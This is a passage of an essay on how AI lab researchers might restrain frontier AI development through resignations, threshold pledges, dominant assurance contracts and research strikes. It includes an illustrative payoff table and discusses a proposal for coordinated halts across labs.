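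Alex Turner, who resigned from DeepMind over the Pentagon contract, replied that people with a say in a company's decisions face the same hard choice in private and with worse incentives, because they own shares, feel loyal to colleagues they like, and think of themselves as part of the company. Hassabis had such a say when Google negotiated that contract, but he didn't secure any binding terms. Turner acknowledged that Hassabis might have prevented something worse, but thought the terms were close to the worst he could imagine.

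Turner has the stronger argument. Insiders do sometimes win, as Google's withdrawal from the drone contest after an ethics review suggests, and outsiders rarely hear about it when they do. But the contract was the kind of decision that insiders should have been best placed to influence.

A position inside a lab also gives someone influence only while they hold it. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind to become chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, doesn't automatically inherit the trust Hassabis had built.

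Jeff Dean's departure, announced at the same time, shows how an employer can limit what it loses when a prominent researcher leaves. Dean and several colleagues left Google to start a company called Discovery Loop, and Google is investing in it. When people who leave join or found another AI company, as Leike and Amodei also did, their skill stays in the industry, so their departure may slow their old employer a little without slowing AI development as a whole.

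### Leaving only if others do

A person who resigns alone bears the full burden, and the lab can usually cover for one missing researcher. Conditional commitments are meant to solve this. People promise to stop work if a stated event occurs, such as their lab training a model without an agreed safety test, or if enough colleagues make the same promise (a threshold pledge).

Suppose ten researchers run a project and all of them want the model delayed. Stopping work costs each person 3 points in pay and career prospects. The lab can cover for five of them, but if six stop it has to delay the model, and each of the ten values the delay at 10 points. The numbers are invented:

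| Researchers who stop | Model delayed? | Each person who stops | Each person who keeps working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | No | −3 | 0 |
| 6 | Yes | +7 | +10 |

Anyone who expects to be the only one to stop would lose 3 points without causing a delay, so all ten keep working, although they all want the delay. They could instead each sign a promise to stop only if at least six people sign. If five sign, nobody stops and nobody loses anything. The sixth signature triggers the pledge, and each of the six gains 7 points overall.

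The pledge can still fail because the four who don't sign do even better, and if too many people hope to be among them, fewer than six will sign. Signers may also break their promise. If exactly six sign, anyone who backs out cancels the delay and loses 7 points, but if eight sign, one can quietly return to work and the delay still happens. A higher threshold makes each signature more likely to matter, but it is harder to reach.

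One remedy is to pay people who sign a pledge if too few others sign, an idea the economist Alex Tabarrok called a dominant assurance contract. Under one proposal for AI labs, engineers would have promised to quit together if 90% of them signed by the end of 2024, and each signer would have received $500 if fewer did. Nobody is known to have offered the money.

### Proposals at frontier labs

The most detailed plan is *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a 2026 proposal modelled on the biologists who voluntarily stopped work towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Signers would stop improving AI models for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier lab signed, for example by taking unpaid leave or doing only safety research. The proposal leaves N and K open and suggests first asking lab employees whether they would accept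 any version.

Under the proposal, a website would check where signers worked and publish a running count for each lab, with the labs' names disguised. It would reveal signers' names only if every lab reached the threshold. This would protect people from retaliation while the numbers were small, but by the proposal's own account, it has no risk-free way to verify a work email address. Foreign staff dismissed for walking out could also lose their visas.

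Requiring every lab to take part addresses the fear that a rival will overtake the labs that halt, but it also lets the least willing workforce block the plan. The suggested list includes xAI, whose staff were absent from "Pacing the Frontier", and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose researchers might risk more than their jobs. Leaving such labs out would limit how long a halt could last. One commenter estimated that the labs he trusted least were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year's halt without them would put them ahead.

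If employees pledge to resign when a particular event happens, fewer of them need to agree on timing, but they have to agree on the event. If the wording is loose, managers will find a way around it. If the event is minor, nobody will believe that employees would give up millions of dollars in shares over it. If it is extreme, quitting may come too late to help.

The proposal's author could not organise it, and there is no public sign that anyone else has started. The nearest thing to an attempt is the "research strike" that union supporters at DeepMind have discussed, mainly over military contracts. Autokaam's *DeepMind London Unionizes, Cracks Google's Pentagon Pitch* adds that strikers would keep making minor updates to avoid detection. Secrecy would protect the strikers, but the strike couldn't pressure managers into concessions unless they noticed it.

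Collective threats can also work against restraint. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used one very effectively to bring back Altman. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* warns that a sudden pause in development would leave many of a lab's employees with little to do, so they might rebel on a similar scale and threaten to join its competitors.

Some lab employees say they would make large personal sacrifices. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of surviving AI, and expected many colleagues would too. A threshold pledge would test that, but it may not restrain a lab for much longer. AI staff told CNN, in remarks that Slashdot reproduced, that they expect to lose bargaining power as models become able to do their jobs. The lab in the example above could then use models to do the work of all ten researchers,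 so no threshold would be high enough.
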